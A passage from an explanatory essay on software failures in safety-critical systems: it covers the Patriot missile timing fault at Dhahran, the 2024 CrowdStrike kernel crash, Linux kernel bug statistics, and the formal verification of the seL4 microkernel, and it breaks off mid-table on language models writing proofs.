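| 26 | The software reaches Dhahran |

The dates when the software left and when it arrived in Riyadh come from a retrospective by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defense. The other dates come from GAO. Army officials told GAO that the delay occurred because transport was difficult to arrange in wartime.

Until the software arrived, crews could have avoided the problem by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But the message of 21 February did not specify how long a "very long" run was. Army officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. They could have worked out the limit from the Israeli figures, because the shift grew in proportion to the running time, so a shift of 20% after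 8 hours would become 50% after 20. GAO found that they never did this calculation. Alpha Battery's computer must have last started on or before 21 February, the day of the message.

Newspapers had described the warning differently the summer before GAO's report. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that the Army had sent no alert because its technicians considered the problem minor and expected crews to restart their computers every few hours. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cited an internal Army memo of 20 February that listed the correction among other improvements, but the follow-up memos mentioned neither the tracking problem nor a need for regular shutdowns. The Patriot program office said it had given the change no significance because it had seen no such tracking problems before. GAO's evidence of a message on 21 February is stronger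 than a newspaper's report that there was none, but none of these accounts mentions the instruction the crews needed, which was to restart the computer.

The message of 21 February was less specific than Insulet's letter, which specified exactly what users should type. It warned about very long run times without defining them, so a Patriot crew that read it carefully could still have decided that four days was not very long.

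### Would a Patriot have stopped the Scud?

The fault explains why Alpha Battery did not fire. But a working battery might not have saved the soldiers, because nobody knows how often Patriot destroyed the missiles it fired at.

Ten days before the attack, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). The Army's estimate of the Patriot's success rate then fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% the following April (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, 1999).

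Davis told Congress that the evidence did not support even the claim of about 70%. The claim had two main sources. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which some crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never meant it as an analysis of Patriot's performance. The other source was a draft report by an Army laboratory, which covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It counted a warhead as destroyed unless somebody had found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. A single engineer had inspected the sites days or weeks later, when many of the craters had been filled in.

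The crews had some reason to believe their reports. A Patriot missile is supposed to explode within a few meters of its target and hit it with metal fragments. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) explains that the computer reported a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near where it had calculated the target should be. The missile could be up to six times the effective distance from the target when this happened. The modified Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots used in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

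Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, was the best-known critic of the Army's claims. He first pointed out that Scuds had done more damage in Israel after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96%. He and his colleague George Lewis then studied television news videos of the engagements. Postol counted 31 attempted interceptions, of which 24 were clear misses and two or possibly three were hits, and he saw no sign that any had destroyed a warhead. According to the Israeli defense analyst Reuven Pedatzur, Israeli officers credited Patriot with destroying at most one warhead.

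General Jay Garner, who replied for the Army at the hearing in April 1992, called Patriot's record "a miracle performance". He acknowledged that the Army had no scientific proof of its success, but said that it had collected the best data it could in a war. By the Army's new estimate, Patriot had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 70% of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and 40% of those in Israel. The Army had high confidence for only 25% of engagements that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. GAO examined those engagements in its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) and found strong evidence of warhead destruction, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for about 9% of all engagements. For the other 16%, the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close.

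GAO did not accept the television videos either. The experts it consulted for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) objected that a single camera cannot show depth, and that at 30 frames a second a Scud could move up to 70 meters relative to the Patriot between frames. Peter Zimmerman, a defense analyst who testified at the same hearing as Garner, argued that the slow frame rate would make a direct hit look like a late explosion behind the target.

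Sullivan and colleagues, physicists whom the American Physical Society had asked to review the dispute, found these objections "largely wanting". Postol and Lewis had counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the Scud appeared at least three times as far from the explosion as it moved between frames. If a Scud moved 70 meters per frame and appeared 210 meters away, the explosion could have happened up to one frame earlier, when the Scud was 70 meters from where it appeared. The true distance would still have been at least 140 meters, and a Patriot's fragments were effective only within about 5 to 10 meters. The cameras could show that a Patriot had missed by a hundred meters or more, though they could not have measured a near miss.

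Critics of the video analysis argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Postol and Lewis's criteria virtually guaranteed a finding of failure. They also saw little point in arguing further, because Patriot had received two major upgrades since the war. Sullivan and colleagues did not see the Army's classified scores for each engagement, and the videos covered only about two-thirds of them. Still, their defense of the videos is convincing for large misses, and the Army's 70% success rate depended partly on an absence of damage that nobody had thoroughly checked. The true rate was probably much closer to Postol's estimate than to the Army's.

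If so, a Patriot fired at Dhahran would most likely have missed. By the Army's figures, it would have had a better than even chance of at least hitting the Scud. The fault therefore reduced the chance that the soldiers in the barracks would survive, perhaps only slightly. Many accounts overstate this by saying that a rounding error killed 28 people.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003

Like the Minuteman, Patriot has no state that is safe in every case. It may let a missile through if it holds fire, or shoot down friendly aircraft if it fires too readily. Patriot did shoot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes.

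On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, without hurting anyone. About a week after that, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These three incidents were a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

The Army already knew from training exercises that the technology for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones worked badly. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, wrote in 2005 that it was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile designed to attack radars, but nobody had corrected this or covered it in operators' training. The shooting down of the F/A-18 may have had a less predictable cause. When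 several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false tracks that looked like incoming ballistic missiles.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over firing. This would help if the operators had better information than the computer. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because the identification system gave them so little information.

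### How militaries buy software

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the main causes of such accidents often lie in how a military buys its software, years before anyone uses it. Contractors have typically followed the *waterfall model*, in which they settle the requirements, then design, write, test and deliver the software, in that order. Users see it only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

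This can contribute to accidents in several ways. Confusing displays remain because nobody tested them with users early enough. Developers don't learn how crews will use the equipment, so they overlook conditions crews could have described. And when testing does reveal a hazard, the contractor may leave it because too much depends on the existing design. Ding offers this explanation as an alternative to Perrow's normal accidents theory and to the high-reliability school, both of which he thinks pay too little attention to what happens before a system enters service.

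The 2003 shootings fit his argument well, since the Army knew about several of the hazards and had not removed them. After the shootings, the Army Research Laboratory began to examine whether Patriot's operators were alert enough. The project eventually reviewed 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming the operators too much. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for decades, considers the acquisition process the biggest obstacle to Patriot's safe performance in that war.

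Ding also cites Dhahran, but his argument is weaker there. He is right that the developers and the crews had very different ideas about how long a battery would run. But the Patriot Project Office was not slow to change the software. It released a correction five days after receiving the Israeli data, and the Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. If Skeel is right, one of these rapid changes made an old rounding error dangerous. Ding also says that a better organizational culture could not have prevented the failure. This seems doubtful, because an organization that took the Israeli warning more seriously could have worked out the 20-hour limit and told crews to restart their computers.

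Ding cites the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which involved 2,627 flights, as evidence that a different approach works better. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles and tests them with users throughout. When the number of flights overloaded the planning tool, Kessel Run's engineers made several repairs within 12 hours while talking to its users.

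This is only one operation, and Ding acknowledges that its success does not show how the approach would perform over years. A failure of the planning tool could have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, whereas a Patriot can kill a crew within a minute. He also looks at three accidents and one success, all American, and does not compare accident rates across development methods. He thinks continuous updating without a fixed specification may not be appropriate for systems where a mistake would be worst, such as nuclear command and control.

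## The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 and faults in operating system kernels

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to millions of computers, which crashed and could not restart. The file was a routine update to Falcon, a program that companies install to detect intruders. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes.

The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, a mistake about as simple as the Zune's. In most programs, the error would at worst have closed the program. Falcon crashed the whole machine because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

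### Why a kernel fault stops the whole machine

A processor can run code in more than one mode. Ordinary programs, such as a web browser, run in *user mode*, where each has its own memory and cannot control the hardware directly. The kernel runs in *kernel mode*, where it can access all the memory and hardware and divides them among programs.

If a word processor tries to read from an invalid memory address, the CPU detects the error and hands control to the kernel, which closes the word processor and frees its memory. Other programs keep running, and the user can reopen the word processor.

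If code in the kernel makes the same bad read, there is normally no lower layer of software to clean up after it. There is also no way to determine which of the kernel's own records are still correct, and continuing might write corrupted data to the disk. Windows therefore stops everything and shows a blue error screen. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), published eight days after the crash, notes that kernel code on any operating system "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application".

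Other companies' code can also run in the kernel, as drivers. Most drivers operate a piece of hardware, but Falcon's main driver monitors the system. Windows notifies it when a program creates a file, for example, and the driver can block the action. According to Microsoft, security companies use drivers because drivers can monitor the whole system, start before most malware, and process large amounts of data quickly. A driver is also harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator privileges.

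### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the program from time to time, and between versions it sends out small files of detection rules, so that Falcon can recognize new methods of attack quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed Windows:

1. In February 2024, version 7.11 of Falcon introduced a template for rules about *named pipes*, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields.
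2. The code that collected the data for these rules supplied only 20 values.
3. A rule can have a wildcard in a field, which matches anything, so the program has no need to look up the value. Until July, every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field.
4. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, and one of them asked for something specific in the 21st field.
5. The next time Windows notified the driver of this kind of activity, the driver looked for the 21st value. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the number there as the address of a piece of text.
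6. There was no valid memory at that address, so Windows stopped.

Before using the address, the driver checked only whether it was zero, which would have meant an empty entry. The leftover number wasn't zero, so it passed the check. The driver needed a *bounds check*, which compares the requested position with the length of the list. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

The mismatch between 21 and 20 had already got past several checks:

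| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | all 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | the test rule matched any value |
| Four releases of rules in March and April | all the rules had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Validator that examined the new rules | it assumed that the code would supply 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification of the driver | it used the rule files available at the time |

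The validator checked the new rules against the template's definition, under which a rule with 21 fields was correct. That definition was wrong about another part of the same program, much as the specification that the Warsaw interlock met was wrong about the outside world.

The first three checks were not separate evidence, because they all depended on the same wildcard. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the March stress test, trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases as the reasons for sending out the new rules. AECL had similarly trusted code with a long record of use, and in both cases the record came from conditions in which the fault could do no harm.

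Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they were not involved in the crash. CrowdStrike's engineers write the detection rules, whereas the company ships the models only with new versions of the program. The crash is therefore not evidence about whether learned components are harder to check.

### Why the machines could not repair themselves

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, and machines that connected after that were safe. But machines that had already received the file had saved it to disk. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that also starts early. When an affected machine restarted, the driver read the file and crashed Windows again, usually before the machine could download a replacement.

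The fix was to start each machine in *safe mode*, in which Windows loads only the most essential drivers, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. Somebody had to do this in person for many of the machines. Recovery therefore took far longer than sending out the file, which had taken little more than an hour. Ten days later, on 29 July, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so nearly all the machines had recovered by then.

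### How large the disruption was

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, less than 1% of the total. The figure is an estimate because Microsoft receives automatic crash reports only from customers who agree to send them, and it collects only a sample. The effects were large despite the small share of devices because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services.

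Airlines were among the worst affected. Delta Air Lines (2024) told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and would lose $380 million in revenue that quarter as a direct result of the crash. According to Aviation News Online's *Cirium's July OTP report shows impact of CrowdStrike disruption*, the aviation data firm Cirium counted more than 5,000 cancelled flights worldwide from 19 to 21 July. Delta's total can be higher because it covers two more days.

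Cancelled flights are easy to count, but it's harder to know how many would have been cancelled anyway because of weather or other trouble. Financial losses are even less certain. Delta was pursuing claims against CrowdStrike and Microsoft for at least $500 million, so it had a reason to present its losses as large. The disruption barely showed in the overall cancellation rate for the year to late August. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *2024 Flight Cancellation Rate Below Pre-Pandemic Levels Heading into Labor Day Weekend* (2024) reported that airlines had cancelled 1.6% of flights by then, a lower rate than in 2022 or before the pandemic.

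The best figures for hospitals come from a 2025 study in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. The researchers probed hospitals' internet-facing services at regular intervals to see which had stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 American hospitals had disruptions, affecting 1,098 services. Of these services, the researchers classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research.

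The researchers measured the loss of service directly, but they had to infer the cause because a probe can't detect why a service has stopped responding. Some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated trouble at the same time. But probes from outside miss most of what happens inside a hospital. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff had to keep records on paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. These figures don't measure harm to patients.

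### How common kernel faults are

The best data on kernel faults come from Linux, because anyone can read its code and the full history of changes to it. Linux runs on everything from refrigerators to spacecraft, and by October 2025 it had more than 40 million lines of code, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

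The classic study is *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), by Chou and colleagues at Stanford. They used a program to search the Linux and OpenBSD kernels for certain kinds of mistakes. Drivers had up to three to seven times as many errors for their size as the rest of the kernel, and faults stayed in Linux for an average of 1.8 years.

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used a much larger set. Linux developers often tag a fix with the change that introduced the fault. Qu collected 125,183 of these pairs and measured the time between the two changes. The average was 2.1 years, but the median was 0.7 years, because a few very old faults raise the average. About 13.5% of the faults lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The oldest had lasted 20.7 years.

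*Race conditions* are faults that appear only when two tasks happen to run in a particular order. They lasted 5.1 years on average, the longest of the types Qu compared. The Therac-25's fault at Tyler was a race condition. Another fault, in the code that tracks network connections, lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. A programmer introduced it while fixing a different fault. The developer who eventually fixed this fault had to run a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes to trigger it.

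Qu also argues that developers are finding faults faster than they used to:

| Year the fault was introduced | Faults found so far | Share found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 69% |

The trend is weaker than it looks. Developers probably found some faults from 2010 within a year, but they likely seldom used the tags at that time, so the quick fixes left no record that Qu could collect. The small number of faults for 2010 also suggests that the tags were rarely used.

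Qu acknowledges that a fault introduced in 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and she treats the share found within a year as the fairer comparison. But that share is also calculated only from faults that people have already found. If another 3,000 faults from 2022 are found later, the share for that year will fall from 69% to about 54%, the same as for 2018. Developers may well have improved, since they now have better automatic tools for finding faults, but we can't tell from these data by how much. Qu's averages also cover only the roughly 28% of fixes that carry a tag.

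Another way to count faults is with the CVE list, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Przymus and colleagues analyzed 6,464 entries for the Linux kernel issued after February 2024, when the kernel's developers took over assigning them. The number of entries rose about tenfold, but this doesn't mean that Linux got worse, because the developers give an entry to almost any fix for a weakness or an unexpected result. They do so because they cannot know how each user relies on the kernel, and a fault that is harmless on one machine may matter on another.

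Przymus and colleagues found almost no relationship between a kernel vulnerability's severity rating and how quickly developers fixed it. The age of the kernel version mattered more. Developers repaired newer versions sooner and left more known faults in older ones. This is a concern for control systems because their owners may keep the same software for many years.

### Finding faults with machine learning

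Qu used her data to train VulnBERT, a model that predicts whether a change to the kernel introduces a fault. It combines a neural network trained on code with 51 hand-written features, such as whether a change locks something without unlocking it. After training on changes up to 2023, VulnBERT flagged 92.2% of the changes from 2024 that had introduced faults and only 1.2% of the others. A simpler model without the hand-written features found nearly as many faults but also flagged 48% of the harmless changes.

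These results would be less impressive in everyday use. Qu reports that 98.7% of VulnBERT's warnings were correct, which is possible at those rates only if about half of the changes in the test were faulty. In practice faulty changes are presumably much rarer:

| Share of changes that are faulty | Correct warnings per 10,000 changes | False warnings per 10,000 changes | Share of warnings that are correct |
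|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,610 | 60 | 98.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 461 | 114 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 119 | 44% |

Even at 44%, the warnings would help a reviewer decide which changes to read closely. But the test measured whether the model could recognize faults that people had already found, so 92.2% is not a count of new discoveries. Some of the "harmless" changes may also contain faults that nobody has noticed yet. Qu's figures imply that many faults introduced in 2024 were still hidden when she collected her data in January 2026.

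### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage, even without finding the fault, by using a *staged release*, in which a company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches them, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. It already did this with new versions of Falcon, which went to its own computers, then to volunteers, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike applied neither precaution to its rule files, which it regarded as configuration data and not as code, so customers who had chosen to stay behind got the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

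The distinction between rule files and code made little technical sense, since a file that determines what a program does can expose a fault in it as easily as new code can. CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages too, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

Staged release would have worked very well here. If the first group had been one in a thousand of the 8.5 million machines, about 8,500 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike would have noticed that they had stopped reporting. Staged release works less well for rare failures. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of showing a crash, while a group of 50,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Staged release would not have helped with the Zunes, because they all froze on the same day.

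The other drawback is delay. CrowdStrike sends out rules quickly to keep up with attackers' new methods, and each extra day of testing leaves the last group of customers unprotected against them. A delay of a few hours would usually be a reasonable compromise, and it would have been enough to catch the faulty update on 19 July.

In September 2024 Microsoft met with security companies to discuss how they could share their methods for releasing updates safely, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). By 2025, members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership with makers of security software, had to commit to safe release practices and to testing how they would respond to an incident, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment*.

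### Moving code out of the kernel

A more ambitious remedy is to keep as much code as possible out of the kernel. Microsoft recommends that security companies put only a small driver there, to collect data and block actions, and do everything else in user mode. If Falcon had read its file of rules in user mode, the bad memory read would have closed only one program, which Windows could have restarted. The computer might have been without some of its protection for a time, but airlines and hospitals could have kept using it. Microsoft has moved some of its own code out of the kernel, including the part of Windows that reads font files.

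Security companies have reservations about going further. In its analysis, CrowdStrike argues that Windows still needs significant work before a strong security product can work without a kernel driver. Sophos, a competitor, also uses kernel drivers and has defended the practice. In Field Effect's *The brass tacks of Windows kernel access* (2024), a programmer who has written such drivers for 25 years calls removing security companies from the kernel a rational reaction to the crash, but does not think it is that simple.

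These companies have a commercial interest in keeping their access, but their technical point is sound. A program in user mode depends on the kernel for its information, and an attacker who gets into the kernel can hide from the program or shut it down. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, because it sells security software and would control what its competitors could see. The case for the small driver is stronger than the case for none, because the small driver gives up little protection and would still have prevented this crash.

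In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would let selected security companies try a new way to run their products outside the Windows kernel. It also announced a recovery feature that fetches a repair over the network when a machine repeatedly fails to start. The recovery feature addresses what made the 2024 crash so slow to fix, and it would help no matter which company's driver was at fault.

### Memory-safe languages

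Most kernel code is in C and C++, which let a program read past the end of a list unless the programmer adds a check. A *memory-safe* language, such as Rust, prevents this kind of mistake, partly by rejecting dangerous code at compile time and partly by adding checks that run with the program.

Rust would have detected the bad read in Falcon's driver, but it might not have prevented the crash. By default, a Rust program that tries to read the 21st item in a list of 20 stops at once, and when a kernel driver does this, it can still bring down the system. The programmer also has to decide what the driver should do when a value is missing, such as ignore the rule, though Rust makes it easier to notice that this decision is needed. Kernel programmers also have to switch off some of Rust's protections in places, for example to work directly with hardware.

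By July 2024 Microsoft had extended the Windows kernel to support Rust. Linux has accepted Rust code since 2022, and in December 2025 its leading developers agreed to stop treating it as an experiment. But nearly all of the Linux kernel is still in C, and rewriting 40 million lines would introduce new mistakes. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* notes that on the day the kernel's Rust code received its first CVE entry, the C code received 159. That comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because the kernel has far more C code in which to find faults.

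Memory safety also would not have prevented many of the mistakes in the earlier cases. The Zune's endless loop and the Patriot's mixed time conversions would have caused the same failures in Rust. Ruling out such errors requires a formal proof, like the one for the much smaller seL4 kernel.

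## seL4, a kernel proved to match its specification

seL4 has around 10,000 lines of code, compared with Linux's 40 million, and in 2009 a team in Australia proved that its C code does what its specification says for every possible input. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that nobody can verify complex control software, although the team kept the kernel as simple as it could.

seL4 is a *microkernel*. It does only the jobs that need full privileges, such as dividing up memory, switching between programs and passing messages between them. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run outside it, in user mode, where a bad memory read like the one in CrowdStrike's driver would stop only one program.

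### What the proof states

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what the kernel does, the executable specification adds how it does it, and the C code is what runs. The team proved that each version *refines* the one above it, which means that it can do only what the version above allows:

behaviors of the C code ⊆ behaviors of the executable specification ⊆ behaviors of the abstract specification

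A small system call (a request from a program to the kernel) illustrates the idea. A program with nothing to do can *yield*, or give up the rest of its turn, and the kernel then chooses what runs next. Suppose the display program has just yielded on this imaginary machine:

| Program | Priority | Ready to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 9 | no, it is waiting for a message |
| Motor | 7 | yes |
| Display | 7 | yes, but now behind Motor in the queue |
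| Logger | 5 | yes |

The abstract specification lets the kernel run any ready program, here Motor, Display or Logger, or stay idle. The executable specification searches the queues from the highest priority down. It removes Radio, which isn't ready, and picks Motor. The C code does the same search using lists of memory addresses. If a programmer had left out the readiness check, the C code would pick Radio, which neither specification allows, and the proof would fail.

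Working through one case like this is only a test. To cover every case, the team defined a relation R that pairs each state s of the C program with a state σ of the specification that describes the same situation. They then proved, for every kernel operation:

if R(s, σ) holds and the C code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds

If the first pair of states matches, the states still match after one operation, and therefore after two, and so on for any number.

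Most of the work went into proving *invariants*, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. For example, each item in a queue links to the next item and the previous one, and these links must agree. The team had to prove that the code that handles queues keeps them in agreement, and that the rest of the kernel does too, since any of it might overwrite the queue by accident. They proved more than 150 invariants.

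They also needed an exact definition of what C code does. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two nearly identical programs that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30. The one written in the language Haskell gives the correct 33-digit answer, but the one in OCaml gives 458,793,068,007,522,304, because OCaml's ordinary whole numbers have a maximum size and wrap around, like the Therac-25's counter. Anyone who ignored this in a proof would wrongly conclude that the OCaml program was correct. Klein and colleagues therefore modelled C's numbers and memory down to the individual byte, and kept the kernel to a subset of C that they could model precisely.

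As long as the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 cannot crash, read past the end of a list or enter an endless loop.

### What the proof found and what it cost

Student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification uncovered another 144. Many of these were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many were serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure. The two counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had yet tested the kernel as thoroughly as an aircraft maker would require.

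One bug resembled the Patriot's mixed time conversions. The hardware returns 255 when no device needs attention. The code checked for 255 in most places but for zero in one.

The earlier step, proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one, led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half corrected mistakes in the design or its algorithms, such as missing checks on user input.

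| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | 2.2 |
| Proving it correct | 11 |
| Building tools and libraries for the proof | about 9 |

The proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues thought they could build a similar kernel in 8 person-years, including the proof.

They also argued that the proof was cheap compared with the usual way of certifying very secure software, which they put at $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a rule of thumb of only $1,000 per line for such certification, or $8.7 million. It puts the whole seL4 project at about 25 person-years, which would be $5 million if a person-year costs $200,000. The proof is cheaper on either figure, but the saving is modest on the lower one, and most software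 never goes through such certification.

The effort of proving that a system matches its specification grows with the square of the specification's size, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the kernel's creators. Linux has about 4,600 times as much code as seL4 had in 2009. If its specification were larger in the same proportion, the proof would take 11 × 4,600², or about 230 million, person-years. Dividing Linux into 4,600 independent parts, each the size of seL4, would reduce this to about 50,000 person-years. Heiser considers this kind of division highly optimistic, because the specifications of the parts would together be larger than a specification of the whole.

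Changes can also take a lot of work to verify. A system call that combined several existing ones took the team a day to write and less than a week to prove. But a new way of replying to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke invariants that much of the proof relied on.

### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof covered only the C code, so it depended on everything beneath that code working correctly. Later work has removed one of the largest assumptions:

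| Assumption in 2009 | Situation now |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | no longer needed on some processors |
| The assembly code is correct | still assumed; about 340 lines on Arm processors |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a correct state | still assumed; about 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works as its makers describe | still assumed |
| The kernel runs on one processor core | still assumed; work on several cores is under way |

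A compiler is a large program with faults of its own, so the team built a tool that compares the compiled machine code with the meaning the proof gives to the C code. If the two match, faults elsewhere in the compiler don't matter. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the first such result for a 64-bit processor design.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel, so the proof holds only if the drivers for these devices are correct or the system has none of them. Some hardware can confine a device to its own part of memory, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists this among the features that no verified version of the kernel yet takes into account.

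The proof itself could contain a mistake, but this is the smallest concern. Isabelle, the program that checks it, relies on a small core of code to decide whether each step is valid, and a separate program can check the result again. Experience with CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, suggests that the method works. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* cites researchers who tested many compilers and were struck that the kind of fault they had found in the others was absent from CompCert's middle stages.

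### Whether the specification is right

Klein and colleagues raise a cynic's objection that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, that its concepts are simpler, and that whole classes of mistakes, such as bad memory addresses, are gone.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem. The part of the abstract specification that covers choosing the next program always allows the kernel to idle, even when programs are ready to run, so a kernel that idled forever would satisfy it. The executable specification rules this out, but only because somebody thought to include a search by priority.

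Nobody can prove that a specification captures everything people want from a system, because what they want is not a mathematical statement. Heiser notes that one can get closer by proving particular properties of the specification. For seL4 these are that a program cannot read or change data without permission, or interfere with another program's access to resources. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that the last of these security proofs was complete for 64-bit Arm processors. The proofs do not cover information that leaks through timing, for instance when one program can tell from a delay what another is doing.

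Even a perfect kernel would run a badly designed program exactly as written. On seL4, the Therac-25's tasks could still have set the magnets for one mode and the turntable for another. In an abstract for the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argues that a system built from verified parts may remain unpredictable as a whole even when each part behaves exactly as proved.

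seL4 can keep programs apart, so engineers can build an interlock as a separate program that the main one cannot corrupt. Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, recommends this in its safety manual, with one program running a machine and another stopping it if a person comes too close. This barrier is better than any in the Therac-25's software, but weaker than the Therac-20's beam circuits because both programs depend on the same processor.

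### A helicopter, a drone and a car

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this separation on an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, in a program that ended in 2017. Engineers installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and moved the less trusted software into separate compartments. DARPA gave professional hackers control of one compartment, and they could not break out of it. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

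These trials are encouraging, but a failed attack, like any test, can't rule out flaws it didn't reach. The trials also don't show how much the proof contributed, because the engineers had also redesigned the software around the kernel, and a good unverified microkernel might have stopped the attacks too. The separation would be equally useful against accidents, since a compartment that can contain a hacker can also contain a malfunctioning program.

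The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since it launched the ONVO L60 in 2024. Heiser also lists a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and unspecified national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years and helped build products on it. Engineers are adapting it for satellites and for a small reconnaissance robot that police and soldiers can throw into a building.

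seL4 is still a niche product. QNX, a commercial microkernel without such a proof, is in more than 275 million cars, according to another of the conference abstracts. seL4 comes with no file system, network software or drivers, and Heiser admits that most successful projects have involved its creators or several graduates of his university. The verified versions have also lagged behind what industry needs. Many control systems run urgent and less urgent tasks on one processor and must guarantee time to the urgent ones. In March 2026, Heiser expected the proof for the version of seL4 that provides this guarantee to be finished in 2027. The seL4 Foundation has since announced that the proof is complete for one processor design, RISC-V.

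### Proofs by language models

A language model seems well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker, Isabelle, rejects any mistake the model makes, and the model can then try again. In medical advice, by contrast, somebody may believe a fact the model invents. The finished kernel contains no learned component, so using a model this way does not make the system harder to check.

Researchers have tested models on theorems from seL4's own proof:

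| System | Model | Theorems attempted | Share proved |
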